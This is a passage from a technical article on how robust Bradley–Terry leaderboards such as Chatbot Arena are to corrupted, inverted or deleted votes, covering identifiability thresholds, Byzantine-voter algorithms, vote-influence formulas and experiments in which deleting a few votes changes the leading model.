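Agarwal and colleagues get a much higher tolerance, one quarter of all pairs, under two further assumptions. The compared pairs form an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which each possible pair is present independently with the same probability p, and the adversary may corrupt at most a share γ of the pairs of any one model. With high probability, the scores are identifiable if γ is below 1/4 and not if it is above. The threshold is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because, when the models are divided into two equal halves, only about half of each model's pairs cross the division. An adversary allowed to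 corrupt a quarter of each model's pairs can therefore corrupt about half of the crossing pairs by targeting only those. The cap on each model matters a great deal for a leaderboard, since someone who wants to promote one model would concentrate on the pairs that include it.

Identifiable scores can still be hard to compute, so the paper also gives an algorithm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any closed loop of models multiply to 1. In the four-model example of the previous section, A beat B 60–40, B beat C 55–45 and C lost to A 35–65. The odds are 1.50, 1.22 and 0.54, and their product is 0.99. If someone changed the record of B against C to 20–80, the product would be 0.20, and at least one of the three pairs would have to be wrong. One loop isn't enough to identify the wrong pair, so the algorithm uses the fact that a corrupted pair usually lies on many loops whose products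 are far from 1.

1. It lists every loop of at most 4 + log n / log(np) models whose product is too far from 1 for chance to explain, where n is the number of models.
2. It gives each pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1. A linear program makes the total suspicion as small as possible, while requiring the values on every listed loop to add up to at least 1 and limiting the total for each model.
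3. It deletes every pair whose suspicion is at least log(np) / (5 log n).
4. It computes the scores from the remaining pairs with a standard spectral method.

The proof holds when up to a fraction log(np) / (125 log n) of each model's pairs are corrupted. If all 427 models have been compared with each other, that fraction is 1/125, or three of a model's 426 pairs. The limit of 1/4 would allow 106. On a sparser leaderboard, a model needs about 150 opponents before the guarantee covers one corrupted pair.

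The loop test also needs many votes per pair, because chance alone makes the products differ from 1. The deviation the test allows depends on L and on b, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With 427 models of equal strength, a loop of three models whose product is too low can fail the test only if each pair has more than 600 votes. Arena's leader is 413 points above the older model that anchors its scale, so b is at least 10.8, which raises the requirement to about 21,000 votes per pair.

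The algorithm did better in experiments than the proof guarantees. On simulated data with 50 models and about 1,600 votes per pair, its error stayed flat until the corruption became severe, while the error of two standard methods rose steadily. In two public real-world datasets, of votes on GIFs and on YouTube videos, the items could be divided so that a single corrupted pair across the division was enough to violate the majority condition. The researchers therefore tested the algorithm on sushi preferences and Irish election ballots, where people had ranked complete lists.

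*CURATRON* (2024) treats the table of win probabilities as a matrix of simple structure plus a few corrupted entries. Its theorem for the Bradley–Terry model allows at most n / (1024μ²) corrupted entries, where μ depends on the clean matrix. For 427 models, if μ is at least 1, that is less than one entry.

### Inverted answers

A pair's record on a real leaderboard mixes honest and dishonest votes. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, model this with two populations. A share η of the answers follows the Bradley–Terry model. The rest follow it in reverse, so that if an honest voter prefers i to j with probability q, an adversarial voter does so with probability 1 − q. The chance that i wins a recorded vote is then

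ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q) = ½ + (2η − 1)(q − ½).

When η is above ½, the inverted answers multiply the model's advantage by 2η − 1 without changing its direction. At η = ½ this factor is zero, so every vote is a fair coin toss and the record contains no information about the ranking. Below ½ the advantage reverses, and an analyst who knew η could restore its direction by reversing every vote.

Detecting an advantage takes a number of votes proportional to one over its square, which is where the main theorem gets its form. It assumes an Erdős–Rényi graph dense enough to be connected, L independent votes on each compared pair and weights within a fixed range. If η is known, the number of votes needed to identify the top K of n models exactly is of the order of

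n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ_K²).

Here Δ_K is the difference between the K-th and (K+1)-th weights, divided by the largest weight. With substantially fewer votes, every method fails for some set of scores. If 10% of answers are inverted, a leaderboard needs 1.6 times as many votes as it would with none inverted. If 25% are inverted, it needs four times as many.

The algorithm first undoes the inversion. If a model won a share Y of the votes on a pair, then (Y − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1) estimates the share that honest voters alone would have given it. The algorithm then splits the pairs at random into two halves and applies Rank Centrality to the corrected shares in the first half. Rank Centrality is a spectral method based on a random walk that tends to move from a model to the models that beat it. Each model's weight is the share of time the walk spends there. The algorithm then refines the weights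 one at a time by finding the value that makes the second half of the data most probable. It adopts that value only if it differs from the current one by more than a threshold, which falls from round to round. Finally, it returns the K models with the largest weights.

When η is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it from how the results of different pairs vary together. The number of votes proven to be enough then grows with the fourth power of 1/(2η − 1) and of 1/Δ_K. Suh and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this growth.

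Inversion is a weak attack on a close contest. If A leads B by 7 points, an inverted voter picks B 51% of the time, compared with 49% for an honest voter. A saboteur would pick B every time, and 2% of such votes are enough to erase the lead, as the two-model calculation above shows.

### Colluding voters

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes that F of K voters are Byzantine, meaning they are dishonest and can answer however they like. These voters know the true scores, the honest votes, the comparison graph and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. The operator must decide which voters will judge which pairs before any votes come in.

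If the Byzantine voters always choose the weaker model, then for some sets of scores the error of plain Rank Centrality stays above a fixed multiple of F/K, however large the dataset. When the strongest model's weight is twice the weakest's and 10% of voters are Byzantine, the proven lower bound on the relative error is only about 0.04%. The damage in simulations was much greater. With 200 items, 100 votes per pair and about 30% Byzantine voters, Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings was near zero, no better than for a random order.

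No algorithm can reliably recover the true scores once half the voters are Byzantine, for the same reason that Mizera and Müller's ceiling holds. If the honest half votes according to one set of scores and the Byzantine half according to a very different one, the votes would be the same with the roles swapped, so no method can be right more than half the time in both cases. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) extends the limit to people who rank a whole list, where a share ε of the rankings come from a scrambled version of the true scores. The smallest achievable error grows like 1/(1 − 2ε) as ε approaches one half.

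Below one half, Datar and colleagues remove voters whose answers look suspicious as a group. For each model i, the procedure is as follows.

1. It picks k voters at random and asks each of them to compare i with every one of its opponents in the comparison graph.
2. It goes through every way of splitting the opponents into two sets. For each split it gives every voter a total, which is high if the voter favoured i against the first set and opposed it against the second.
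3. It finds the median total and marks the voters who are far from it.
4. If a split has more marked voters than chance would explain, it removes them.

Rank Centrality then computes the weights from the remaining votes. The median is reliable because most voters are honest, and checking every split catches groups that attack any particular set of opponents. A Byzantine voter whose totals stay close to the median remains in the data but can do only limited damage. The number of splits doubles with every extra opponent, so a faster version divides the opponents into batches of about log₂ n and checks each batch separately.

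The main theorem assumes an Erdős–Rényi graph and a share of Byzantine voters at most (1 − s)/2, for some positive margin s. Each pair needs at least 18 d_max / s² votes, where d_max is the largest number of opponents that any model has, and d_min is the smallest. With high probability the relative error is then at most

480 b^(5/2) · max(d_max / k, √(log k / d_min)).

The relative error is the length of the vector of errors in the weights divided by the length of the vector of true weights. For 427 models, with every pair compared, the theorem requires at least 7,668 votes per pair. Even if all the models were equally strong, its bound on the relative error would be about 70, or 7,000%.

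The constants in the faster algorithm are so conservative that it cannot remove any voter unless there are more than about 10²¹ items. Datar and colleagues therefore used much lower thresholds in their experiments, which the proof does not cover. With these thresholds, the algorithm roughly halved Rank Centrality's error under the attack that had increased that error most, in which all the Byzantine voters followed the same arbitrary ranking.

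The required data also differ from Arena's. A voter would have to compare one chosen model with all its opponents, or with about nine of them in the faster version, whereas Arena's visitors see pairs that the platform picks at random. The proof also assumes that each voter gives a fixed number of answers, so limiting the share of Byzantine voters limits their share of votes, but on Arena some visitors cast far more votes than others.

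A small share of Byzantine voters can affect a large share of pairs. If 1% of voters are Byzantine and each pair has 100 votes from randomly chosen voters, about 63% of pairs contain at least one Byzantine vote. That is far above the limit of 1/4 that Agarwal and colleagues prove for pairs, even though 1% is far below the limit of 1/2 for voters.

Methods for training language models on human preferences treat each comparison as the unit of corruption. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a correction term for each comparison to the fit, and a penalty that keeps most of the corrections at zero. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a trimmed fit, like the estimators that Neykov and Müller study, and drops a share ε of the comparisons. Neither approach has much evidence for identifying false votes near the top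 of a leaderboard, because when model A should beat model B 51% of the time, a false vote for B is almost as plausible as an honest one.

### How small a gap the guarantees can resolve

A small error in the scores as a whole can still reverse the top two models. If Arena's leader has a weight of 1, the runner-up, 7 points behind, has a weight of 0.960, and the tenth model has 0.861. The top ten weights alone form a vector of length 2.86. Lowering the leader's weight by 0.020 and raising the runner-up's by the same amount makes them equal. This error has length 0.028, which is 1.0% of 2.86, so an estimate with a relative error of 1% can put the wrong model first. Including the other 417 models lengthens the true vector but not the error, so the relative error needed is even smaller. Swapping the sixth and seventh models, which are one point apart, takes a relative error of at most 0.12%.

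The 7,000% that the theorem of Datar and colleagues allows in the best case is therefore thousands of times too large to settle first place. Agarwal and colleagues bound the sum of the absolute errors, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, by

c b² log b · √(log n / L),

where c is an unspecified constant. On this scale Arena's top two weights differ by at most 0.0044. Even if the factor in front of the square root were only 1, the bound would be 0.24 with 100 votes per pair, and bringing it down to 0.0044 would take more than 300,000 votes per pair. Without c, b² log b alone is about 280 for the range of scores on Arena.

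Suh and colleagues avoid this problem by including the gap in their theorem. Their algorithm keeps the error of every individual weight small, and if every error is less than half the gap between the K-th model and the next, the algorithm identifies the top K correctly. The required number of votes therefore includes the factor 1/Δ_K². For first place on Arena, Δ₁ is 0.040. Ninth and tenth place are one point apart, so Δ₉ is 0.0050, and identifying the top nine takes about 63 times as many votes as identifying the leader. If η is unknown, the proven requirement for the top nine is about 4,000 times that for the leader. Third and fourth place have the same published score, and if their true scores were equal too, no number of votes would identify the top three.

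Other methods also need a minimum gap. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the ranking that agrees with the most recorded comparisons, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Voters may differ in how clearly they distinguish the models, but each must be more likely to prefer the better of any two, which rules out adversaries. The bound on the number of wrongly ordered pairs contains one over the square of the smallest such preference. For the preference implied by a one-point gap and Arena's numbers of models and votes, the bound without its constant would be about 6 million pairs, while the board has only 90,951.

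Some recent work relaxes the assumption that all pairs are equally likely to meet. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) lets an adversary raise the chance that chosen pairs meet, while every vote remains honest. This adds data but can harm the estimate by making the comparison graph lopsided. The paper proves that a weighted maximum-likelihood fit still recovers the top-K set exactly, with nearly the fewest comparisons possible. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, prove a similar result for Rank Centrality. They bound the error of each weight separately, as ranking requires. However, their conditions for the unweighted method require about 120,000 models even if all are equally strong.

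A few newer studies measure how much corruption a particular dataset or method can tolerate. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) simulated networks of 100 to 500 participants ranking 5 to 15 alternatives to find the smallest share of corrupted participants that changes the consensus by one swap. That share was small in small networks, where the honest signal is noisy, and larger in big ones.

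*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) comes closest to answering what leaderboard readers want to know. It computes how many corrupted votes a claim that one model is better than another can withstand, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a false order. In one test with 8,000 votes, the certificate withstood added votes equal to 17% of the total, or replaced votes equal to 8.3%, against theoretical limits of 20% and 10%. These limits match those for a model that wins 60% of its votes. Its wins exceed its losses by 20% of the votes, so cancelling its lead takes that many added losses or half as many flipped wins.

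The paper then applies the method to Arena's public file of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Claims about well-separated pairs withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 added votes, or half as many flipped ones, and the claim about the closest pair withstood about 200 added votes. These limits apply to one claim at a time. Certifying every pair at once requires stronger evidence for each, and under that requirement no certificate could establish whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the top models of the time, ranked higher.

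## How much one vote changes the gap between two models

A local calculation can directly estimate how many votes separate first place from second, which the guarantees for whole sets of scores are too loose to show. It finds how much one vote changes the gap between two models, then divides the gap by that change to get the number of corrupted votes needed to close it. The estimate is good when the corrupted votes are few compared with the votes that determine the two scores. Raw ranks on Arena follow the scores, so two neighbouring models swap places as soon as the gap between them changes sign.

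### The influence of a vote

Give every vote a weight w, normally 1. Dropping a vote lowers its weight to 0, and adding a vote raises the weight of a new one from 0 to 1. For a vote between models a and b, let y be a's result (1, ½ or 0, as before) and let p be the fitted chance that a wins. The difference r = y − p is the vote's residual. Because the fitted scores predict each model's actual number of wins, the residuals balance:

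Σ w · r · (eₐ − e_b) = 0.

The sum runs over all votes, and eₐ is a column of zeros with a 1 in model a's position.

Now raise the weight of one vote by a small amount δ. This upsets the balance by δ · r · (eₐ − e_b), and the scores have to shift to restore it. When they shift, the expected result of each vote changes by p(1 − p) times the change in the gap between its two models. Adding up these changes over all votes gives L · Δθ, where Δθ is the shift in the scores and

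L = Σ w · p(1 − p) · (eₐ − e_b)(eₐ − e_b)ᵀ.

L is the Hessian of the fit, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. It is also a weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph. Each diagonal entry is the total of p(1 − p) over one model's votes, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the total over the votes between two models. Balance returns when L · Δθ = δ · r · (eₐ − e_b). Solving for Δθ, taking the difference between the shifts of models i and j, and dividing by δ gives the vote's influence on their gap:

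r · (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eₐ − e_b).

L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L. It replaces the ordinary inverse, which doesn't exist because raising all the scores together changes no prediction.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applies this formula to all three kinds of corruption. Adding a vote moves the gap by about its influence, and dropping it moves the gap by about the same amount in the other direction. Flipping a vote drops the original result and adds the opposite one. The residuals of a win and a loss differ by exactly 1, so a flip moves the gap by about the matrix factor (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eₐ − e_b), however likely the original result was.

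Adding or removing a whole vote is a larger change than the calculation assumes, because it also changes L. Oyarhoseini and colleagues correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h when a vote is removed and by 1 + h when one is added, where h = p(1 − p) · (eₐ − e_b)ᵀ L⁺ (eₐ − e_b) is the vote's leverage. Flipping a vote needs no correction, because L depends on which models were compared and on their scores, but not on which model won.

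The example with three models and thirty votes is small enough to compare these estimates with exact refits. A starts 12 points ahead of B, and the table gives A's lead after each change.

| Change | First-order estimate | With leverage correction | Exact refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a win of A over B | −11 | −13 | −13 |
| Add a win of B over A | −13 | −11 | −11 |
| Flip a win of A over B | −36 | −36 | −36 |
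| Drop a win of C over B | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Drop a win of A over C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The estimates are close even though one vote is more than 3% of this dataset. The table also shows that deleting C's win over B, a vote that didn't involve A, can move B into first place.

### Why surprising results count most

Deleting C's win over B moves the gap by 17 points, while deleting A's win over C moves it by 8. The matrix factors are almost the same, at 0.137 and 0.141, so the difference comes from the residuals. C is the weakest of the three models, so its win over B was an upset and has a residual of 0.67. A's win over C was the likely result and has a residual of 0.32.

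Deleting an unexpected result moves the scores further than deleting an expected one, and the difference grows with the gap in strength between the models. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win has a residual of 0.1 and a loss has one of −0.9, so deleting the loss moves the scores nine times as far. Huang and colleagues changed the leader in a dataset of 57,477 votes by deleting two, both losses by a leading model to a much weaker one. Deleting a tie between equal models does almost nothing, because its residual is zero.

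How surprising a vote is affects how much the gap changes when the vote is dropped or added, but not when it is flipped. Matching the effect of one flip should therefore take about one divided by the size of the typical residual in drops, which is two for even contests and somewhat less for upsets. In six of the seven datasets that Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested, changing the leader took between 1.5 and 2 times as many drops as flips. In the seventh, a web-development leaderboard, it took 15 times as many.

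The influence formula in Huang and colleagues' appendix contains an extra factor of p(1 − p) that the derivation above does not produce. For evenly matched models, this factor divides every influence by four, which leaves their order unchanged. For a result with odds of nine to one, it would divide the influence by about eleven, so a search that used the formula would underestimate the influence of upsets. The reversals they report are valid whether or not their search used it, because they refitted the scores after each deletion.

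### Effective resistance

The matrix factor depends on where the two models in a vote sit in the comparison graph. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes it through an analogy with electric circuits. In this analogy, a wire connects each pair of models, and its conductance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the pair's votes. If one unit of current enters the network at i and leaves at j, the matrix factor for a vote between a and b is the voltage difference between a and b.

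The voltage difference between i and j themselves is their effective resistance,

Rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ).

More votes between i and j lower the effective resistance between them, and so do votes that connect them through other models, because the current then has more routes. Close contests lower it more than lopsided ones, since a vote with even odds adds 0.25 to the conductance of its link and a vote with odds of nine to one adds 0.09.

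No two points in the circuit can differ in voltage by more than i and j do, so among votes with the same residual, none moves the gap more than a direct vote between the two models. Votes on other pairs matter to the extent that current flows through their links. In the example where D had met only C, no current from A to B passes through the link between C and D, so changing those ten votes cannot affect A's lead over B. On large boards, most votes between two other models carry very little of the current. In Chatbot Arena data, every vote that Huang and colleagues deleted to make two models swap places involved at least one of the two.

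Effective resistance also determines the confidence interval for the gap. Sampling noise shifts the scores by about L⁺ Σ r(eₐ − e_b). When the Bradley–Terry model holds and votes are independent, the covariance matrix of that sum is L. The scores then have covariance L⁺ L L⁺ = L⁺, and the variance of the gap between i and j is Rᵢⱼ. Any change to the graph that makes a gap more uncertain therefore also makes that gap easier to move with a direct vote.

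This variance formula is an approximation. Han and colleagues prove that it becomes exact as the number of models M grows, provided that the square of L's second-smallest eigenvalue, multiplied by Rᵢⱼ, is much larger than (log M)⁴. For 427 equal models with 20,000 evenly spread votes each, the product is about 10,000 and (log M)⁴ is about 1,350.

Arena's actual fit also reweights frequent pairs, which changes the weights w, and includes style terms, which add columns to the regression. The influence formula still works with the full Hessian in place of L, but the circuit is then only an approximation.

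### A balanced leaderboard

The following results are derivations from the influence formula, not published theorems. Suppose M models are equally strong and every pair has met equally often, with n votes per model. Every vote then has p = ½ and adds ¼ to the conductance of its link. Solving the circuit gives an effective resistance of 8(M − 1)/(Mn) between any two models, which is about 8/n when M is large.

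A decisive vote has a residual of size ½, so adding a direct vote between i and j moves their gap by about 4/n logits, and flipping one moves it by about 8/n. A vote between one of them and a third model has half the matrix factor, so adding one moves the gap by about 2/n, and flipping one moves it by about 4/n. Votes between two other models don't change the gap, because by symmetry all the other models have the same voltage.

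This result does not require equal pairings. Han and colleagues prove that in a well-connected graph where no pair is compared more than once, the unweighted effective resistance is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is model i's number of comparisons. With a conductance of ¼ for each vote, this again gives 4/n + 4/n. It is enough for both models to have been compared with many well-connected opponents of similar strength.

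If two neighbouring models have 20,000 votes each and are 5 points (0.029 logits) apart, one direct vote moves the gap by 0.0002 logits, or 0.035 points. Reversing the gap therefore takes adding or dropping about 144 direct votes, or flipping 72. The standard error of the gap is √(8/20,000) = 0.02 logits, or about 3.5 points, so a 5-point lead is well within normal sampling noise.

An adversary who adds votes can in principle put all 144 on the pair in question, but one who deletes or flips recorded votes may run out of votes between the two models. If a model's 20,000 votes are spread evenly over 426 opponents, the two models have met only about 47 times, and the leader won about 24 of those. After deleting all 24 wins, the adversary must delete votes from contests with other models, which is half as effective, so the total rises to 264 deletions. The same shortage raises the number of flips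 to 120.

Upsets account for part of the difference. The trailing model has an 80% chance of beating an opponent rated 240 points below it, so deleting one of its losses to such an opponent moves the gap by 3.2/n instead of 2/n. If there are enough of these losses, the number of deletions needed falls from 264 to about 174.

### Budgets in standard errors

Let z be the gap divided by its standard error. In the balanced case the gap is z√(8/n) and each direct vote moves it by 4/n, so reversing it takes about

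z√(n/2) added or dropped votes,

and half as many flips. With n = 20,000 this is 100 votes for each standard error. A lead that only just reaches significance at the 95% level has z = 1.96, and 196 votes reverse it, slightly less than 1% of one model's votes. With 1,000 votes per model, a lead of equal significance takes only 44 votes to reverse, but these are 4.4% of one model's votes.

To put the trailing model ahead by a statistically significant margin, an adversary must shift the gap by a further 1.96 standard errors, which replaces z with z + 1.96. For the 5-point gap above, this raises the number of added votes from 144 to about 340.

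If N votes are spread evenly over M models, each model has n = 2N/M votes, because every vote involves two models. The budget is then z√(N/M) votes, or z/√(NM) of all votes. With Arena's 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, one standard error corresponds to about 147 votes, or 0.0016% of the total. The leader's 7-point lead would be about three standard errors, and reversing it would take about 436 added votes or 218 flips. These figures assume equal vote counts, which Arena's models do not have.

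If two models truly differ by a fixed gap of Δ logits, z grows with the square root of n, so the budget is Δ · n/4 and doubles when the data doubles. For a 5-point gap, the budget is 0.72% of one model's vote count, or 0.36% for flips, however large the count becomes. If the two models are truly equal, the fitted gap is only noise and z stays around 1. Doubling the data then raises the budget by a factor of only √2, so the share of votes needed shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate.

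The fixed-gap calculation agrees with the earlier one for contaminated votes. If there are only two models and all n votes compare them directly, the effective resistance is 4/n and an added vote moves the gap by 2/n. Erasing a 7-point lead then takes added votes equal to 2.0% of the total, the same as the share of false votes that erases it in Huber's model.

On a large leaderboard, the fixed-gap budget is Δ/(2M) as a share of all votes. This share does not depend on the number of votes, but it falls as models are added, because each model then accounts for a smaller part of the data. Adding weak models can therefore make first place look more fragile, since the percentage of votes needed to change the leader falls even if the number stays the same.

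*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) extends this distinction to any estimate that solves a smooth set of equations, including a Bradley–Terry gap. To first order, the largest change from deleting a share α of the data is the product of noise and shape. The noise is the standard error multiplied by √N. The shape describes how evenly the influence is spread over the deleted observations, and it never exceeds √(α(1 − α)). As data accumulate, both settle at non-zero values, so deleting a fixed share of the data can still move the estimate even as the standard error shrinks to zero. On a balanced board of 427 models, deleting the most damaging 0.01% of all votes can move a chosen gap by about 8 points, whether the board has one million votes or a hundred million.

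The paper's limit on the shape also implies a minimum number of deletions, though the paper does not state it in this form. To first order, reversing a gap of z standard errors requires deleting at least about z² votes. An adversary can get near this minimum only when a few votes account for most of the uncertainty. In the four-model example, where D's position rests on ten votes against C, A leads D by 254 points with a standard error of 123. Here z² is about 4, and reversing the gap takes six deletions. On the balanced board, the uncertainty is spread over thousands of votes, so reversing a gap of 1.4 standard errors takes more than a hundred deletions instead of two.

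### Searching for the most damaging votes

Real leaderboards are not balanced, so finding the budget means searching the recorded votes. Trying every subset is impractical. Broderick and colleagues calculate that checking every set of four observations out of 400 would take more than 33 years at one refit per second. They propose a faster method, the approximate maximum influence perturbation, which can be applied to the gap between two models.

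1. Fit the scores and compute the influence of every vote on the gap.
2. Sort the votes by how much their removal would shrink the gap.
3. Go down the list, adding up the influences, until the total exceeds the gap. The number of votes so far is the estimated budget.
4. Delete those votes and refit the scores to see whether the order really changes.

One demonstration of the method used a microcredit trial with about 16,500 households. The original regression estimated that access to credit lowered business profits by 4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that removing one household would change the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars, and refitting the regression without that household gave a gain of 0.4. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

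Huang and colleagues extend the method from one gap to the set of top k models. Their program pairs each model inside the set with each model outside it, checks the pairs with the smallest gaps first, and stops at the first reversal. For the top ten of 427 models there are 4,170 pairs, but the program rarely has to check them all. Checking both the top one and the top five in a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop. Arena has released its leaderboard code, so anyone with the vote data can run the final refit with the same software.

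The approximation only suggests which votes to delete. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model without those votes gives the exact ranking, so a reversal that the refit confirms is certain. Huang and colleagues checked the deletions that their program proposed for changing first place in nine datasets, and all nine changed the leader. A confirmed reversal proves that the budget is no larger than the number of votes deleted, but a smaller set of deletions might also work.

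### Why a failed search proves little

The search may miss a reversal that exists. The approximation computes each vote's influence as if all the others were still present, then adds these influences together. The sum is too small if deleting one vote makes the next one more influential, an effect statisticians call masking.

The four-model example shows how large the error can be. Each of C's seven wins over D has an influence of about 25 points on A's lead over D. Together they account for only 174 points of the 254-point lead, so the procedure adds A's wins over C, which have an influence of less than 2 points each, and estimates a budget of 53 deletions. The true budget is six deletions, all of them C's wins over D. The first deletion moves the gap by 27 points and the sixth by 120, because each one weakens the link between C and D. A search limited to six deletions would choose the right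 votes but predict a change of only 149 points, so it would miss the reversal if it refitted only when it predicted one. Huang and colleagues' program has an option to refit every pair regardless of the prediction, which would find the reversal.

Refitting once does not help if the sorted list starts with the wrong votes. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, studied this problem in ordinary linear regression, trying to reverse the sign of a coefficient by deleting less than 1% of the data. Methods that add up individual influences failed even with a single explanatory variable and an intercept. One cause was a point so far from the others that the fitted line passed almost through it. This made its residual and estimated influence tiny, although removing it would have changed the line substantially. Another cause was a small clump of distant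 points, where deleting any one barely moves the line because the others remain.

The remedy that worked best was a greedy search, which deletes the single most damaging observation, refits, recomputes every influence and repeats. It was the only method that passed all of Huang, Burt and colleagues' tests, on both artificial and real data. In the four-model example, it would delete C's wins over D one at a time and find the reversal at the sixth deletion. It is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of votes that causes a reversal, because the best pair to delete need not include the best single vote.

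Masking is probably a minor problem for two well-connected models at the top of a large board. With 20,000 votes each, the leverage of a direct vote is about 0.0001, so one deletion barely changes the influence of the next. Masking is a greater risk for new models and for models connected to the rest by only a few pairings. A greedy search also takes less computation for a plain Bradley–Terry fit than for most regressions, because all votes with the same pair and the same outcome have the same influence. Even 427 models allow fewer than 273,000 combinations of pair and outcome, however many votes the board has. Huang and colleagues did not use a greedy search in their study of leaderboards, so the numbers of deletions they report are upper limits on the minimum needed.

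## Experiments that remove or flip recorded votes

Huang and colleagues ran their search on seven sets of votes on AI models and, for comparison, on two sets of sports results. The largest of the seven holds 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Three others come from specialised versions of the site: Vision Arena for questions about images, Search Arena for models that search the web, and WebDev Arena for building web pages. For the fifth, 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, judged models' answers to MT-bench, a fixed list of multi-turn questions. In the last two, language models judged answers from Chatbot Arena and MT-bench. The AI models in all seven sets date from 2023 to 2025, so the results don't describe the current top of Arena.

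The table gives the number of deletions that changed first place, and a refit confirmed each change. Ties count as half a win for each side.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
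| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

First place was harder to overturn with AI judges than with human voters on Chatbot Arena, but easier on MT-bench. The sports results span almost the same range as the votes, although basketball games don't depend on anyone's opinion. The basketball figure probably counts games twice. FiveThirtyEight's file has one row per team for each game, and 14 of the 17 deleted rows form seven consecutive pairs, which suggests that the deletions involve only ten games.

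### The two decisive votes

Removing two votes, both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, moves that model ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview into first place on Chatbot Arena. In one, a visitor asked how to write Python classes that other people can install and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which ranked 22nd. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which ranked 45th. Parts of the paper give the two GPT-4 models in the opposite order, but deleting a model's losses can only raise its score.

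Huang and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers. It rated both pairs as easy to tell apart (4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale) and favoured GPT-4's answer each time. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggested in MIT News' *Study* (2026) that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

Even if both votes were mistakes, the ranking without them isn't necessarily correct. The search covered only votes that hurt GPT-4-0125-preview's ranking. GPT-4-1106-preview presumably also lost to some weak models, and deleting two of those losses as well would roughly restore the original order.

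### How close the top two were

On a balanced leaderboard, reversing a gap of z standard errors takes about z√(n/2) deletions, where n is the number of votes per model. The Chatbot Arena dataset has 64 models with an average of 1,796 votes each, so reversing a gap of one standard error would take about 30 deletions. A lead that two deletions can reverse is therefore at most about 0.07 standard errors, which is less than one Arena point. Neither of the two deleted votes compared the leaders directly, but a loss to a much weaker model has nearly as much influence as a direct comparison.

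A separate experiment leads to the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader kept first place in 77. Deleting a random share α of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models by √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, which is 0.1 for 1%. If shifts of that size reverse the lead 23% of the time, the lead is about 0.07 standard errors. When they deleted 0.1% of the votes, the leader changed in 3% of trials, which implies a lead of about 0.06. In each of the other eight datasets, the leader kept first place in all 100 trials that deleted 1% of the votes.

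A lead this small would be unusual even between two equally good models. With 1,800 votes each, sampling noise alone would separate such models by a median of two thirds of a standard error, and reversing that gap would take about 20 deletions. Two or fewer deletions would be enough about 5% of the time. The two-vote figure is therefore partly luck, and another sample of votes on the same two models would probably have given a larger number.

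Changing the leader takes more deletions when close rivals are removed first. It took 38 deletions after Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving one of the two GPT-4 versions, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place. By the same rule, these correspond to leads of very roughly one and two standard errors.

### Why the share of all votes misleads

The same conversion works for the other datasets with a known number of competitors. For small leaderboards, it uses the exact effective resistance from the previous section, 8(M − 1)/(Mn), instead of 8/n. The conversion assumes evenly matched competitors and equal vote counts, so the last column is only a rough guide.

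| Dataset | Competitors | Votes per competitor | Share deleted | Implied lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 64 | 1,796 | 0.003% | 0.07 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 64 | 1,561 | 0.018% | 0.3 |
| NBA basketball | 50 | 4,396 | 0.015% | 0.4 |
| ATP tennis | 10 | 56 | 2.16% | 1.1 |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 6 | 800 | 1.67% | 1.8 |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 6 | 1,118 | 2.74% | 3.6 |

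The tennis leader is only about one standard error ahead, which is well within chance, while the leader on MT-bench with human annotators is clearly ahead. Tennis still looks almost as robust as MT-bench by the share of data needed to change the leader, because it has so few matches that six make up a large part of them.

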